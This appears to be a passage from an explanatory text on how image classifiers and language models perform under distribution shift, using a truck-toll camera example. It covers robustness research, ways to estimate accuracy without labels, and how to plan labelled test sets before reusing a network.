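The method also worked on pictures collected for practical purposes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging with *α* = 0.5 gained 6.2 points on camera-trap pictures from new locations and 3.5 points on satellite pictures, and it lost at most 0.3 points on familiar data. The original network had scored below 30% on both tasks, so averaging can help even when that network does poorly on its own. On the car models in Stanford Cars, averaging raised ordinary test accuracy from 91.6% to 93.3%.

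An *α* of 0.5 was close to the best value in most of these experiments, but a developer can't check this for a particular road without labels from that road. A developer also can't predict the score in any one context from the average score across the five sets. The averaged network labelled 89.4% of the artworks correctly but only 64.7% of the sketches.

### Why image-text networks hold up better

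CLIP loses about 6 points between the original ImageNet test and the rebuilt one, while most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's greater robustness: the number of training pictures, the kinds of picture, the captions used in training, the phrases used to classify, and the contrastive training method, which uses matching and mismatched pairs.

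To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 to match these pictures with their texts and another to predict the usual class labels. The two networks had roughly the same effective robustness (accuracy above the usual line), and neither came close to CLIP. Since both learned from the same pictures, the captions apparently made little difference.

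They then kept a more varied collection of pictures and removed most of the language. They pretrained a vision transformer on about 15 million Flickr pictures without captions. For fine-tuning, they used the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, with that class as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets. One trained on all the pictures with their full captions did only slightly better, with 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were more robust than networks of similar accuracy trained on ImageNet.

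The other possible causes also seemed to matter little. Changing the wording of the phrases altered CLIP's accuracy but didn't make it much more robust, and contrastive training on ImageNet's pictures brought little or no gain in robustness. Miller and colleagues found that more pictures of the same kind only move a network along the line, so the number of pictures can't be the cause either. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training pictures were more varied. On this view, captions help only indirectly, by letting developers use pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

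This is fairly good evidence against captions as the main cause, but the networks in the controlled experiments were much less accurate than CLIP, and the cause might differ at a larger scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

If variety is the cause, a larger network won't necessarily help with kinds of pictures that its training collection lacked, such as trucks seen from above at night through a dirty lens. The toll operator can't check whether CLIP's collection included such pictures, because it is proprietary to OpenAI.

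### What pretraining can and cannot repair

Even pretraining with excellent coverage may not correct a bias in the labelled pictures used for fine-tuning. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining can help with failures on kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data, but not with failures caused by biases in those data.

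Their theorem concerns logistic regression, which is in effect a head with no backbone below it. It assumes that the training inputs leave some directions uncovered and that the training error has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then ends at

final weights = *w*\* + (part of the initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs)

where *w*\* depends only on the training data. Pretraining can affect the second term but not the first.

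In the loading-dock example, let *x*₁ be +1 if a picture contains a dock and −1 if it doesn't, and let *x*₂ be +1 if the vehicle is shaped like a truck and −1 if it isn't. The classifier outputs "truck" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is above zero. Trucks and docks always appear together in the training pictures, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays what it was after pretraining.

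Suppose pretraining left a weight of 0.2 for the dock and 1.0 for the shape. If one label in ten is wrong, the error has a minimum, and training ends there with weights of about 0.7 and 1.5. A truck on a street then scores −0.7 + 1.5 = 0.8, so the network labels it correctly. If pretraining had instead left 1.0 for the dock and 0.2 for the shape, the truck would score −1.5 + 0.7 = −0.8, and the network would label it "car".

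Now suppose the training pictures also include some trucks on streets and some cars at docks. The two inputs then vary separately, so the labelled data determine both weights, and training ends at the same weights wherever it starts. If blur makes the shape unreliable and most trucks are still at docks, the dock will keep a positive weight. In the simple model, starting from a better pretrained network can't change this.

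The researchers tested whether practical networks behave similarly. They took 78 networks trained from random weights on ImageNet and fitted the usual line between ordinary and shifted accuracy. They then measured how far above that line 55 pretrained networks scored after fine-tuning on ImageNet. This distance is a network's effective robustness, so a network that scores 70.4% on new pictures when the line predicts 68.6% has an effective robustness of 1.8 points. On sketches, some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the best of the 55 had only 1.80 points, although the largest network had a billion weights and had learned from 2 billion captioned pictures. CLIP's smaller drop on the same test doesn't contradict this, because that network was not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

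In more controlled experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures. Pretraining helped when the test pictures had a colour tint absent from the fine-tuning data, or when they were upside down. It gave almost no effective robustness when the tint was a clue to the class in the fine-tuning pictures but not in the test pictures, or when only the class frequencies changed.

Natural shifts usually mix new kinds of picture with familiar ones. The researchers therefore trained another classifier to estimate which shifted pictures could have come from ImageNet, and used it to split three test sets. For sketches and artworks, pretraining helped much more on the pictures that looked unlike ImageNet's. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, it helped very little on either part, perhaps because the pictures are harder but not of a new kind. The distinction is a useful rule of thumb, but it isn't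 enough to predict how much pretraining will help with a particular shift.

So a broadly pretrained network may well help the toll operator with darkness or a lower camera, but it is unlikely to help if the labelled pictures taught it to rely on the dock.

### Correcting the fine-tuning data

The two kinds of failure have different causes, so developers can combine remedies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with a method that retrains the head on data balanced across groups, and tested the combination on satellite pictures from later years. The two remedies mostly corrected errors on different pictures, and together they gave more effective robustness than either alone.

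They also found that the fine-tuning set can be very small if the bias is carefully removed. The task was to decide whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, had blond hair. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use signs of gender as a shortcut. The researchers took 32 pictures of women and edited a copy of each to change the hair from blond to another colour or the reverse. This gave 64 pictures in which age, gender and hairstyle were unrelated to hair colour.

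A CLIP network fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was more robust than the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA, measured by accuracy on the group each handled worst. The groups included men, although the 64 pictures showed none. Networks trained from random weights on edited pictures also became more robust, but they needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy. Pretraining seems to have made up for the small set's lack of variety.

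The truck developers could try something similar by editing pictures so that the same truck appears at a dock and on a street. But the hair experiment had only two classes and a bias the researchers already knew about.

### Biases that come with the backbone

A pretrained network can also bring its own biases. By the theorem, training on the target preserves whatever the initial weights contain, useful or harmful, in directions that the target data don't cover. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) investigated whether harmful associations survive in practice.

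They first planted a misleading cue by adding a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset and adapted it to other tasks whose training pictures had no squares. They then added the square to test pictures that the adapted network had labelled correctly, and counted how often the label became wrong. With a frozen backbone, the square caused extra mistakes on every target dataset they tried. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect. In another test on CIFAR-10, the other network designs were less affected than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning.

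The developers of a target network could try to remove such an association by adding the square at random to pictures of every class, so that the square doesn't predict the class. This worked with full fine-tuning but only partly with a frozen backbone. Freezing therefore protects the backbone's harmful associations along with its useful features, a drawback that Kumar and colleagues' averages don't show.

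Salman and colleagues found the same with more natural biases. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which dogs often appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned it on pictures without people. Even after full fine-tuning, the network tended to answer "dog" when a person was present. In another experiment, the source pictures contained four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. After further training on equal numbers of old and young women, the network was still more likely to call a man old. With a frozen backbone, adding men to the target set in balanced numbers didn't remove the bias.

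In these two experiments the researchers strengthened the bias on purpose, but ordinary ImageNet networks showed similar effects. Networks trained on ImageNet associate chain patterns with its chain-link fence class and yellow circles with its tennis ball class. CIFAR-10 has neither class, but when Salman and colleagues laid a chain pattern over its test pictures, ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 shifted their answers heavily towards particular classes. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift.

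An overlaid pattern is cruder than most things a camera will record, so the experiment doesn't establish how much such biases reduce accuracy in practice. It does show why a target test set can miss them. If no picture from the first motorway contains a fence, testing on those pictures can't show how the truck network will respond to one. Pictures taken through a chain-link fence on the second motorway might reveal the bias.

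### Prompts from new users

Large language models learn from far more varied material than most image classifiers, and people can use them as classifiers by describing the classes in a prompt. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how such models perform when the prompts change after fine-tuning. They tested the models on following users' instructions in general, including writing stories and explanations, so their results don't give an error rate for classification.

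Researchers used WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They sorted the English prompts by time, place and user group, with the groups based on how early people had started and how many prompts they sent. They then fine-tuned three openly available models with 7 to 14 billion weights on prompts from one period, place or group and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model's answers with those of an "oracle", a copy of the same original model fine-tuned on data that included the new period, place or group. GPT-4o, another language model, judged which answer was better.

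| What changed | Model lost to the oracle | Model won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

The rest were mostly ties. The paper calls the average loss rate of 73% a performance drop, but the rate measures how often matching training data would have helped, not how far accuracy fell. A model loses a comparison even if its answer is only a little worse, so it could lose 88% of them and still give acceptable answers. The loss rate is therefore closer to Calderon and colleagues' target drop than to a count of mistakes.

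The results for time are modest, since the older model won almost as often as it lost, although its disadvantage tended to grow as the gap lengthened. The results for users and places are much more one-sided, and larger changes in the prompts do not always explain the difference. Seegmiller and Preum measured similarity with a score called MAUVE, which was 0.96 for random samples of the same prompts. It averaged 0.61 between user groups and 0.54 between periods, so the groups were slightly more alike than the periods, yet the models lost twice as often across groups. One possible reason is that frequent users often sent variations on a template. The oracle's training data excluded the test prompts but probably included others by the same people, which would give it an unusually large advantage.

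Better answers in one group's training data can't explain the pattern, because the researchers trained models on each group and tested them on the other. If the first group's data had better answers, models trained on it would have had an advantage, and models trained on the second group would have had a disadvantage.

Model size made little difference. A model with 14 billion weights lost 89% of its comparisons on new user groups, and one from the same family with 7 billion lost 88%. Each was compared with an oracle of its own size, so the larger model may still have given better answers overall. But its size and broad pretraining did not remove the benefit of fine-tuning on prompts from its intended users.

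## Can failure be foreseen without labels from the new context?

The camera on the second motorway takes thousands of pictures a day, but somebody has to label each one by hand. Several methods try to foresee failure without these labels. Some test whether the new pictures differ from the old ones, some estimate the network's accuracy on the new pictures, and some flag individual pictures that the network may get wrong.

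### Testing for a shift

The operator can check whether two roads produce different pictures by training a second classifier to tell the pictures apart. Suppose the operator takes 200 pictures from each road, trains this classifier on 200 of the 400 and tests it on the rest. If the roads produce the same kind of picture, it should be right about 100 times. If it is right 120 times, the operator can be fairly sure that the pictures differ, because guessing would do that well only about three times in 1,000.

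Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested a method for detecting shifts on handwritten digits and small photographs, which they altered with noise, rotation, missing classes and other changes. The method detected 21% of the shifts with 100 altered pictures and 67% with 10,000.

A more successful method compares, for each class, the probabilities that the network already in use gives to old and new pictures. If 80% of the old pictures but only 65% of the new ones get a "tanker" probability of 0.1 or less, the gap at that value is 15 points. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest such gap and calculates how often chance would produce one at least as large. Each of the five classes adds a chance of a false alarm, so the test for each class allows only a 1% risk, to keep the overall risk at 5%. This method detected 47% of the shifts with 100 pictures and 79% with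 10,000.

Even the better method detected only 14% of the small shifts with 100 pictures and 54% with 10,000, so a test that detects no shift is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

A test that finds a difference shows only that the inputs have changed, and the change may be harmless. In one experiment, the old pictures showed 100 objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests detected the difference easily, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new pictures. Rabanser and colleagues even found a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which are supposed to be alike. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. An operator who installs a new camera will probably get a positive result anyway, because networks can tell collections apart by faint traces of picture size.

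Accuracy falls if a larger share of the new pictures are of a kind that the network gets wrong. Some newer monitors aim to raise an alarm only then. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes one and proves that it works under certain assumptions about how the data change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a simpler remedy on pretrained networks, mostly with tables of data. A monitor that looked only for differences in the data raised no alarm in 50% of harmless cases on average, and in 83% when it also required a fall in the network's confidence. On one set of bank marketing data, though, confidence collapsed despite a harmless shift, and the monitor raised no alarm only 23% of the time, with or without the extra check. The check can also cancel a true alarm if the network is overconfident.

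### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The operator mainly wants to know what share of the network's answers are right. A simple estimate is the network's average confidence, where confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. An average of 0.9 suggests that 90% of the answers are right. But networks are often too confident in new contexts. On new versions of ImageNet's pictures, this estimate was off by 18 percentage points on average, or 6 after a standard correction fitted to the source data.

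Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use confidence differently, in a method called average thresholded confidence, or ATC. It needs labelled pictures from the source but none from the target. The threshold *t* comes from the source:

share of source pictures with confidence below *t* = source error rate

The same threshold then gives the estimate for the target:

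predicted target error rate = share of target pictures with confidence below *t*

Suppose the truck network mislabels 80 of 1,000 held-out pictures from the first motorway, an error rate of 8%. The developers set the confidence threshold, say at 0.70, so that 80 of the 1,000 pictures fall below it. If 200 of 1,000 pictures from the second motorway have a confidence below 0.70, the predicted error rate there is 20%.

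Some of the 80 pictures below the threshold may be classified correctly. For example, 50 could be wrong and 30 right, with another 30 mistakes above the threshold. The count of 80 mistakes is still correct because the high-confidence mistakes offset the low-confidence correct answers. The estimate for the second motorway depends on the same balance. Suppose 150 of the 200 pictures below the threshold are wrong and 50 are right. The estimate is then correct only if there are 50 mistakes above the threshold. If there are 150 mistakes above it, 300 answers are wrong in total and the accuracy is only 70%.

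ATC can fail when a network relies on a shortcut. A network that recognizes trucks only by the loading dock labels a truck on a street as a car with its usual confidence, so ATC predicts the same accuracy as before, however many trucks are on streets. The method can work if the network also uses the truck's shape. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut. As the shortcut becomes less reliable, the estimate follows the true accuracy, provided the reliable feature keeps the same range of values. If the reliable feature's most clear-cut values disappear, the estimate is too high.

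In their experiments, a version of ATC that used all the class probabilities, after the same correction, was off by less than 5 points on average for digits, photographs, satellite pictures, cells and product reviews. On a collection of online comments, a version that used only the highest probability was off by about 7. The errors were larger when familiar classes had unfamiliar members, as would happen if a network learned "truck" from pickups and tippers and was then tested on tankers. The average error then ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across datasets, but earlier methods did worse.

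ATC also did well in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which tested performance estimates for the two rarest classes in a cardiac dataset. ATC was off by 3.2 points on average, compared with 15.1 for uncorrected average confidence.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another estimate uses several networks. Two networks agree on a picture if they give it the same label, right or wrong, so nobody needs to know the correct one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that agreement often follows the same kind of straight line as accuracy. If we plot each pair's agreement on the new pictures against its agreement on the old ones, on the probit scale, the points lie close to a line:

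Φ⁻¹(agreement_new) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(agreement_old) + *b*

When this happens, nearly the same *a* and *b* also link a network's accuracy in the old context to its accuracy in the new one. The developers can therefore find the line from unlabelled pictures and use it to estimate a network's new accuracy from its known old accuracy.

For the rebuilt ImageNet test, the agreement line had *a* = 0.972 and *b* = −0.274. A network with 80% accuracy on the original test has a probit value of 0.842. For the rebuilt test, the line predicts 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, which corresponds to 70.7% accuracy. The true accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 68.7%, so the estimate is 2 percentage points too high.

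A more precise version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new pictures. It needs at least three networks, but these can be checkpoints saved during a single training run. With checkpoints, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet one.

The table compares this version with ATC for collections of independently trained networks. It shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

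| New pictures | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite pictures from later years | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Cells from new batches of experiments | 0.27 | 2.97 |
| Animals at new cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 |

Both methods did worst on the animals and the tumours, where an estimate would be most useful because accuracy in the original context is a poor guide to accuracy in a new one. If an estimate of 90% has a typical error of 12 points, a hospital can't use it to determine whether the network meets a requirement of 85%. On the animals, even a simple average of the network's confidence had an error of 4.46 points, slightly lower than that of agreement.

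One advantage of agreement is that developers can check without labels whether the points form a line. The agreement line accounted for only 23% of the variation between pairs on the tumour slides and 42% on the animals, compared with at least 97% on the other six shifts in the main analysis. A developer who saw such a scatter would know not to trust the estimate.

A straight line doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, though. On another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, agreement and accuracy both followed almost perfect lines, but the slopes differed and the estimates were off by 3.9 points. The researchers observed the match between the two lines in many experiments but couldn't fully explain it. It also held only for neural networks, not for other kinds of classifier.

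### Flagging unfamiliar pictures

These estimates describe a whole collection of pictures. A toll system also has to decide what to do with each picture as it arrives, and a few strange ones may hardly affect an average. When a shift altered only a tenth of the pictures, the better of the two shift tests detected it 25% of the time in a sample of 100. Out-of-distribution detectors score how unfamiliar each picture is, so the system can send the strangest ones to a person.

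The simplest detector flags a picture when the network's confidence is below a threshold, and ATC builds on this idea. Other detectors compare the picture's features with those of the training pictures, or check whether several networks disagree about it.

A network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a system that reads traffic signs in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the designers planned for. A rare European sign is within them, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A detector that looks for differences from the training pictures could catch the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it is less likely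 to flag the third, which was in those pictures.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 vehicles that pass in a day are of a kind absent from the truck network's training data. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 18 of the new vehicles and 499 ordinary ones. Someone would have to check 517 pictures a day, and two of the new vehicles would still be missed.

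Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, provide some evidence of how well such a filter works when unfamiliar inputs become more common. They used networks that sort messages to a digital assistant by what the user wants. A filter accepted an answer only if it seemed reliable, based on the network's confidence, the gap between the scores of the top two classes, disagreement between repeated runs and several other signals. They usually aimed for at least 90% of the accepted answers to be right.

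About 6% of the messages in the original pool were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the assistant's purposes. When the researchers raised this share to 30% and left the filter unchanged, only 75.3% of the accepted answers were right. They then used a classifier to estimate how the mix of messages had changed, and adjusted the filter accordingly. This raised the share of accepted answers that were right to 86.7%, but the filter accepted only 68.7% of messages. When they used the exact proportions instead of the estimates, 93.5% of accepted answers were right, but the filter accepted fewer than half of the messages.

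These figures come from one dataset of short texts, so they may not apply to pictures. But confidence can mislead with pictures too. The camera-trap network that misclassified a bobcat as a cat had an average confidence high enough to pass a threshold of 0.70.

### When the pictures stay the same

All these methods fail under concept shift, in which the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same. When the toll authority moves pickups to the truck toll, the network gives the same answers as before with the same confidence, so the share of pictures below ATC's threshold and the agreement between networks don't change. A classifier trained to tell the old pictures from the new ones does no better than guessing. No method that uses only the pictures and the networks' answers can detect the shift, because neither has changed.

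Garg and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new context without an assumption about how the two contexts are related, even with perfect knowledge of the source and of the new inputs. The assumption must determine how likely each label is for each new input, which is also enough to construct the best possible classifier.

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift, in which P(y|x) stays the same. One such method, importance weighting, gives more weight to labelled source pictures of the kinds that are more common in the new context. Suppose a tenth of the labelled pictures from the first motorway show dusk, and the network mislabels 20% of those and 5% of the daytime ones. Its overall error rate is 6.5%. If half of the pictures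 on the second motorway show dusk, the estimate there is ½ × 20% + ½ × 5% = 12.5%. This estimate is reasonable if dusk pictures are equally hard on both roads, which importance weighting assumes.

A different assumption can give a different answer for the same pictures. Suppose 30% of trucks but only 10% of other vehicles appear as blurred shapes. On weekdays, when half the traffic is trucks, three quarters of the blurred shapes are therefore trucks, so the network labels them all "truck". Suppose also that it labels every clear picture correctly. On a Sunday, the operator finds that 7% of the pictures clearly show trucks, 81% clearly show other vehicles and 12% are blurred.

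If a blurred shape is still a truck three times out of four, the network is wrong about a quarter of the blurred pictures, or 3% of all pictures. But the operator could instead suppose that only the share of trucks has changed, from 50% to 10%. Blurred trucks would then make up 3% of all pictures (30% of 10%), and other blurred vehicles would make up 9% (10% of 90%). The network would be wrong about that 9%. The Sunday pictures fit both explanations equally well, but the network would make three times as many mistakes under the second.

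A few labels may not be enough to reveal a small change of this kind. In another experiment with the assistant's messages, Priye and colleagues kept the inputs the same and turned some of the network's confident correct answers into errors. When the shift was 2.5%, their monitor detected it in only 11.3% of cases within 2,000 "probes". The monitor obtained labels for 5% of the messages, so it wasn't label-free. If a probe is one message, the monitor had about 100 labels by then, and a 2.5% shift would have added only two or three errors among them. It also checked two signals at 40 points and corrected for making so many checks, so each check needed strong evidence to raise the alarm.

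New labels helped when the shift was 5%. After the researchers used them to reset the filter, 91.3% of the accepted answers were right, but the filter accepted only about half of the messages. When the shift was 10%, no setting passed their test, so the filter accepted nothing.

The inputs and the labelling rule can also change together, as they do in Sentiment140, a collection of tweets. Its 1.6 million training tweets were labelled by emoticon, with a smiling face meaning positive and a sad one negative. People labelled the 359 test tweets by hand. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* reports that a linear head on GPT-2's features identified which set a tweet came from with 91.4% accuracy. With random weights in GPT-2, a linear head still reached 86.9%.

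By the standard of a shift test, this is a clear warning. Yet a GPT-2 fine-tuned on 20,000 of the emoticon tweets scored 83.5% on other emoticon tweets and 84.1% on the hand-labelled tweets. The second figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so performance could have fallen slightly, but it certainly did not fall sharply.

The similar scores don't prove that the two sets were equally easy, because the emoticon labels contain mistakes. Some tweets contained only a user's name after the emoticon was removed, so the same text could appear with both labels. No classifier can get both right, which lowers the score on the emoticon tweets and might hide a real loss on the other set. The comparison was possible only because people had labelled the 359 tweets in that other set.

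## What should be tested before a network is reused?

Before the truck network sets tolls on the second motorway, somebody has to label pictures from there to test it. Labels cost money, so the operator should decide in advance which pictures to collect. The operator should also decide in advance how many mistakes are acceptable and what to compare the network with, because a developer who has already seen the results can usually find a standard that the network meets.

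### Writing down the context

The plan starts with a description of where and how the operator will use the network. Autonomous vehicle engineers call this the operational design domain. In Hodge and colleagues' development process, it sets the limits of the safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nobody can assume that the argument holds outside those limits.

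For the truck network, the description might specify two camera models, a mounting height of five to seven metres, daylight, and one vehicle per picture. It should define the five truck types under the current toll rules and list exclusions such as fog. The system or a person must be able to check each limit while the network is in use, so "good visibility" is too vague, but "the lane markings 50 metres away are visible" would do. The description should also cover what happens outside the limits, for example that a person classifies the picture.

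The developers then list how this context differs from the one that supplied the training pictures. A useful checklist comes from *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), which gives three reasons why medical models perform differently from place to place: populations vary, measurements vary, and both change over time. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, for example, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. A motorway near a port may differ from an inland one in a similar way.

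The list should also include improvements. Van Calster and colleagues warn that better measurements can make predictions worse, because the model learned from poorer ones, so a sharper camera is a reason to test. The developers can't tell from the list which differences matter, but they can use it to work out what the test pictures must include.

### Which pictures to label

The developers draw the test pictures at random from the second motorway's traffic, across all the cameras, hours and seasons in the description. Pictures from July can't show how well the network performs in snow, so the operator must either wait for winter or exclude snow for now. The developers should also keep dirty and badly lit pictures, unlike the Thai eye study, which tested only photographs clear enough to grade.

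A random sample may contain too few pictures of an uncommon condition, so the developers can label extra ones and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the description includes night, when a fifth of the traffic passes. The developers label 200 pictures from the day and 200 from the night, and the network gets 190 and 162 right. That is 352 of 400, or 88%. But night pictures make up half of the test and only a fifth of the traffic, so the accuracy to expect in use is:

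0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 81% = 92.2%

Pictures of the same vehicle must not appear in both the training and test data. If a truck passes the same gantry every morning, a network can learn its logo and dents, which would raise the network's test score if the pictures were split at random. *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* describes the same problem with bacterial samples and recommends keeping all of a patient's samples on one side of the split. The truck developers can use number plates to group the pictures by vehicle in the same way.

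To estimate accuracy at a new site, developers have to test the classifier on whole sites that were left out of training. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend training on all sites but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this until every site has been left out once. The developers then train the final model on all the data.

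Suppose the operator has labelled pictures from six gantries, and the accuracies on the gantries left out are 93%, 92%, 91%, 90%, 89% and 73%. The average is 88%, but the next gantry could resemble the last of these. A rough 95% range for a new site is

average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *s* is the standard deviation between sites, *k* is the number of sites, and *t* is a constant that depends on *k*. Here *s* is 7.5 points and *t* is 2.57, so the range is 88% ± 21 points, or from 67% to the maximum of 100%. Six sites are too few for a precise range, but it is still a better warning than the average alone. Van Calster and colleagues report a similar calculation for a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19, based on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87.

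The test labels need checking. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, and all seven agreed on only 52. Truck types are easier to label, but if 3% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect network will score only 97%. Two people could label each picture independently and settle disagreements with vehicle registration records. Hodge and colleagues also want people other than the developers to test a network before it goes into a safety-critical system.

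### How many pictures are enough

Suppose the developers draw 400 pictures purely at random and the network again gets 352 right. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* pictures is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which gives 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12/400), or 3.2 percentage points. The true accuracy is probably between 84.8% and 91.2%. If the operator requires 85%, the result is promising but not quite sufficient. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,000 pictures, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,000.

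The formula doesn't work when a network makes no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of zero. We can instead find the highest error rate at which a perfect score would not be too unlikely. A network with error rate *e* gets all 300 pictures right with probability (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *e* is about 1%, so a network that makes no mistakes on 300 pictures could still have an error rate of about 1%. With 10,000 vehicles a day, that would mean about 100 wrong tolls a day.

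Both calculations assume that the pictures are independent. If the 400 pictures came from only 20 hours of recording, 20 from each hour, glare or rain would affect many of them together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between mistakes within a group. With *ρ* = 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 400 pictures give about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3.2 to 5.4 points. A few pictures from each of many hours would make a better sample.

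Checking whether a network meets a required error rate takes more labelled pictures than people tend to expect. Suppose the operator requires an error rate below 10% and accepts a 5% risk of approving a network that doesn't meet this. With 179 labelled pictures, the network can make at most 11 mistakes and still pass, because a network with a 10% error rate would make 11 or fewer slightly less than 5% of the time. Priye and colleagues calculate that a network with a true error rate of 5% would pass this test about 80% of the time.

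If the operator wants the same guarantee for each of 50 groups of vehicles, with an overall risk of 5%, each group needs 450 pictures, or 22,500 in all. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407 pictures. A network that is only slightly better than the requirement is therefore almost impossible to approve, and improving it may cost less than labelling that many pictures.

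### Comparison with the alternatives

An accuracy of 88% could be better or worse than that of the method the operator would otherwise use. The developers should test the existing process, such as roadside sensors that count axles, on the same vehicles. They should also test a network trained from random weights on the same truck labels, to check for negative transfer.

Using the same vehicles for every method makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the sensors get 336 of the 400 right, or 84%. The network is right and the sensors wrong for 30 vehicles, and the reverse is true for 14. Only these 44 vehicles affect the difference, which is 16/400, or 4 points. Its margin of error is

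1.96 × √(30 + 14 − 16²/400)/400 = 3.2 points

so the network is probably better. If the two scores had come from separate samples of 400, the margin would have been 4.8 points, and the developers couldn't have ruled out a tie.

Comparing cases that are alike in other ways can also expose shortcuts. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The first drop isn't necessarily a fault, because age and recent falls are real evidence of a fracture. The second is more worrying, because the scanner model doesn't cause fractures. The truck developers could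 compare trucks with other vehicles in the same lane at the same hour. If the network does much worse on these, it may have learned to identify trucks by their use of the slow lane.

### Errors by group and by class

A network can have high overall accuracy and still fail on one group of pictures, so the developers should report errors separately for each truck type, camera, hour and kind of weather. These groups are often small. If only 10 of the 400 pictures show tankers and the network gets 5 right, its true accuracy on tankers could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The developers should report this range, since "50%" alone would look too precise, and label more tankers to narrow it.

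How often a class occurs also affects how likely an answer is to be correct. Suppose the network is meant to raise an alarm for every tanker. It flags 90% of tankers (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 95% of other trucks (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 trucks on two roads.

| | 20% are tankers | 2% are tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Other trucks flagged | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
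| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 94.9% |

Nearly three quarters of the alarms on the second road are false, and staff may start to ignore them. This happens even though the network detects the same share of tankers and wrongly flags the same share of other trucks as before, and its overall accuracy rises slightly. The developers can require a higher score before the network raises an alarm, but it will then miss more tankers. They can calculate the accuracy and the share of false alarms for a new road from its share of tankers, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same there.

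### Calibration

The operator may want to accept the network's answer automatically when its confidence is high and send the other pictures to a person. This works only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose 8,000 of the day's 10,000 pictures pass the confidence threshold, with an average confidence of 97%. The operator would expect 240 mistakes, but if only 91% of those answers are right, there will be 720.

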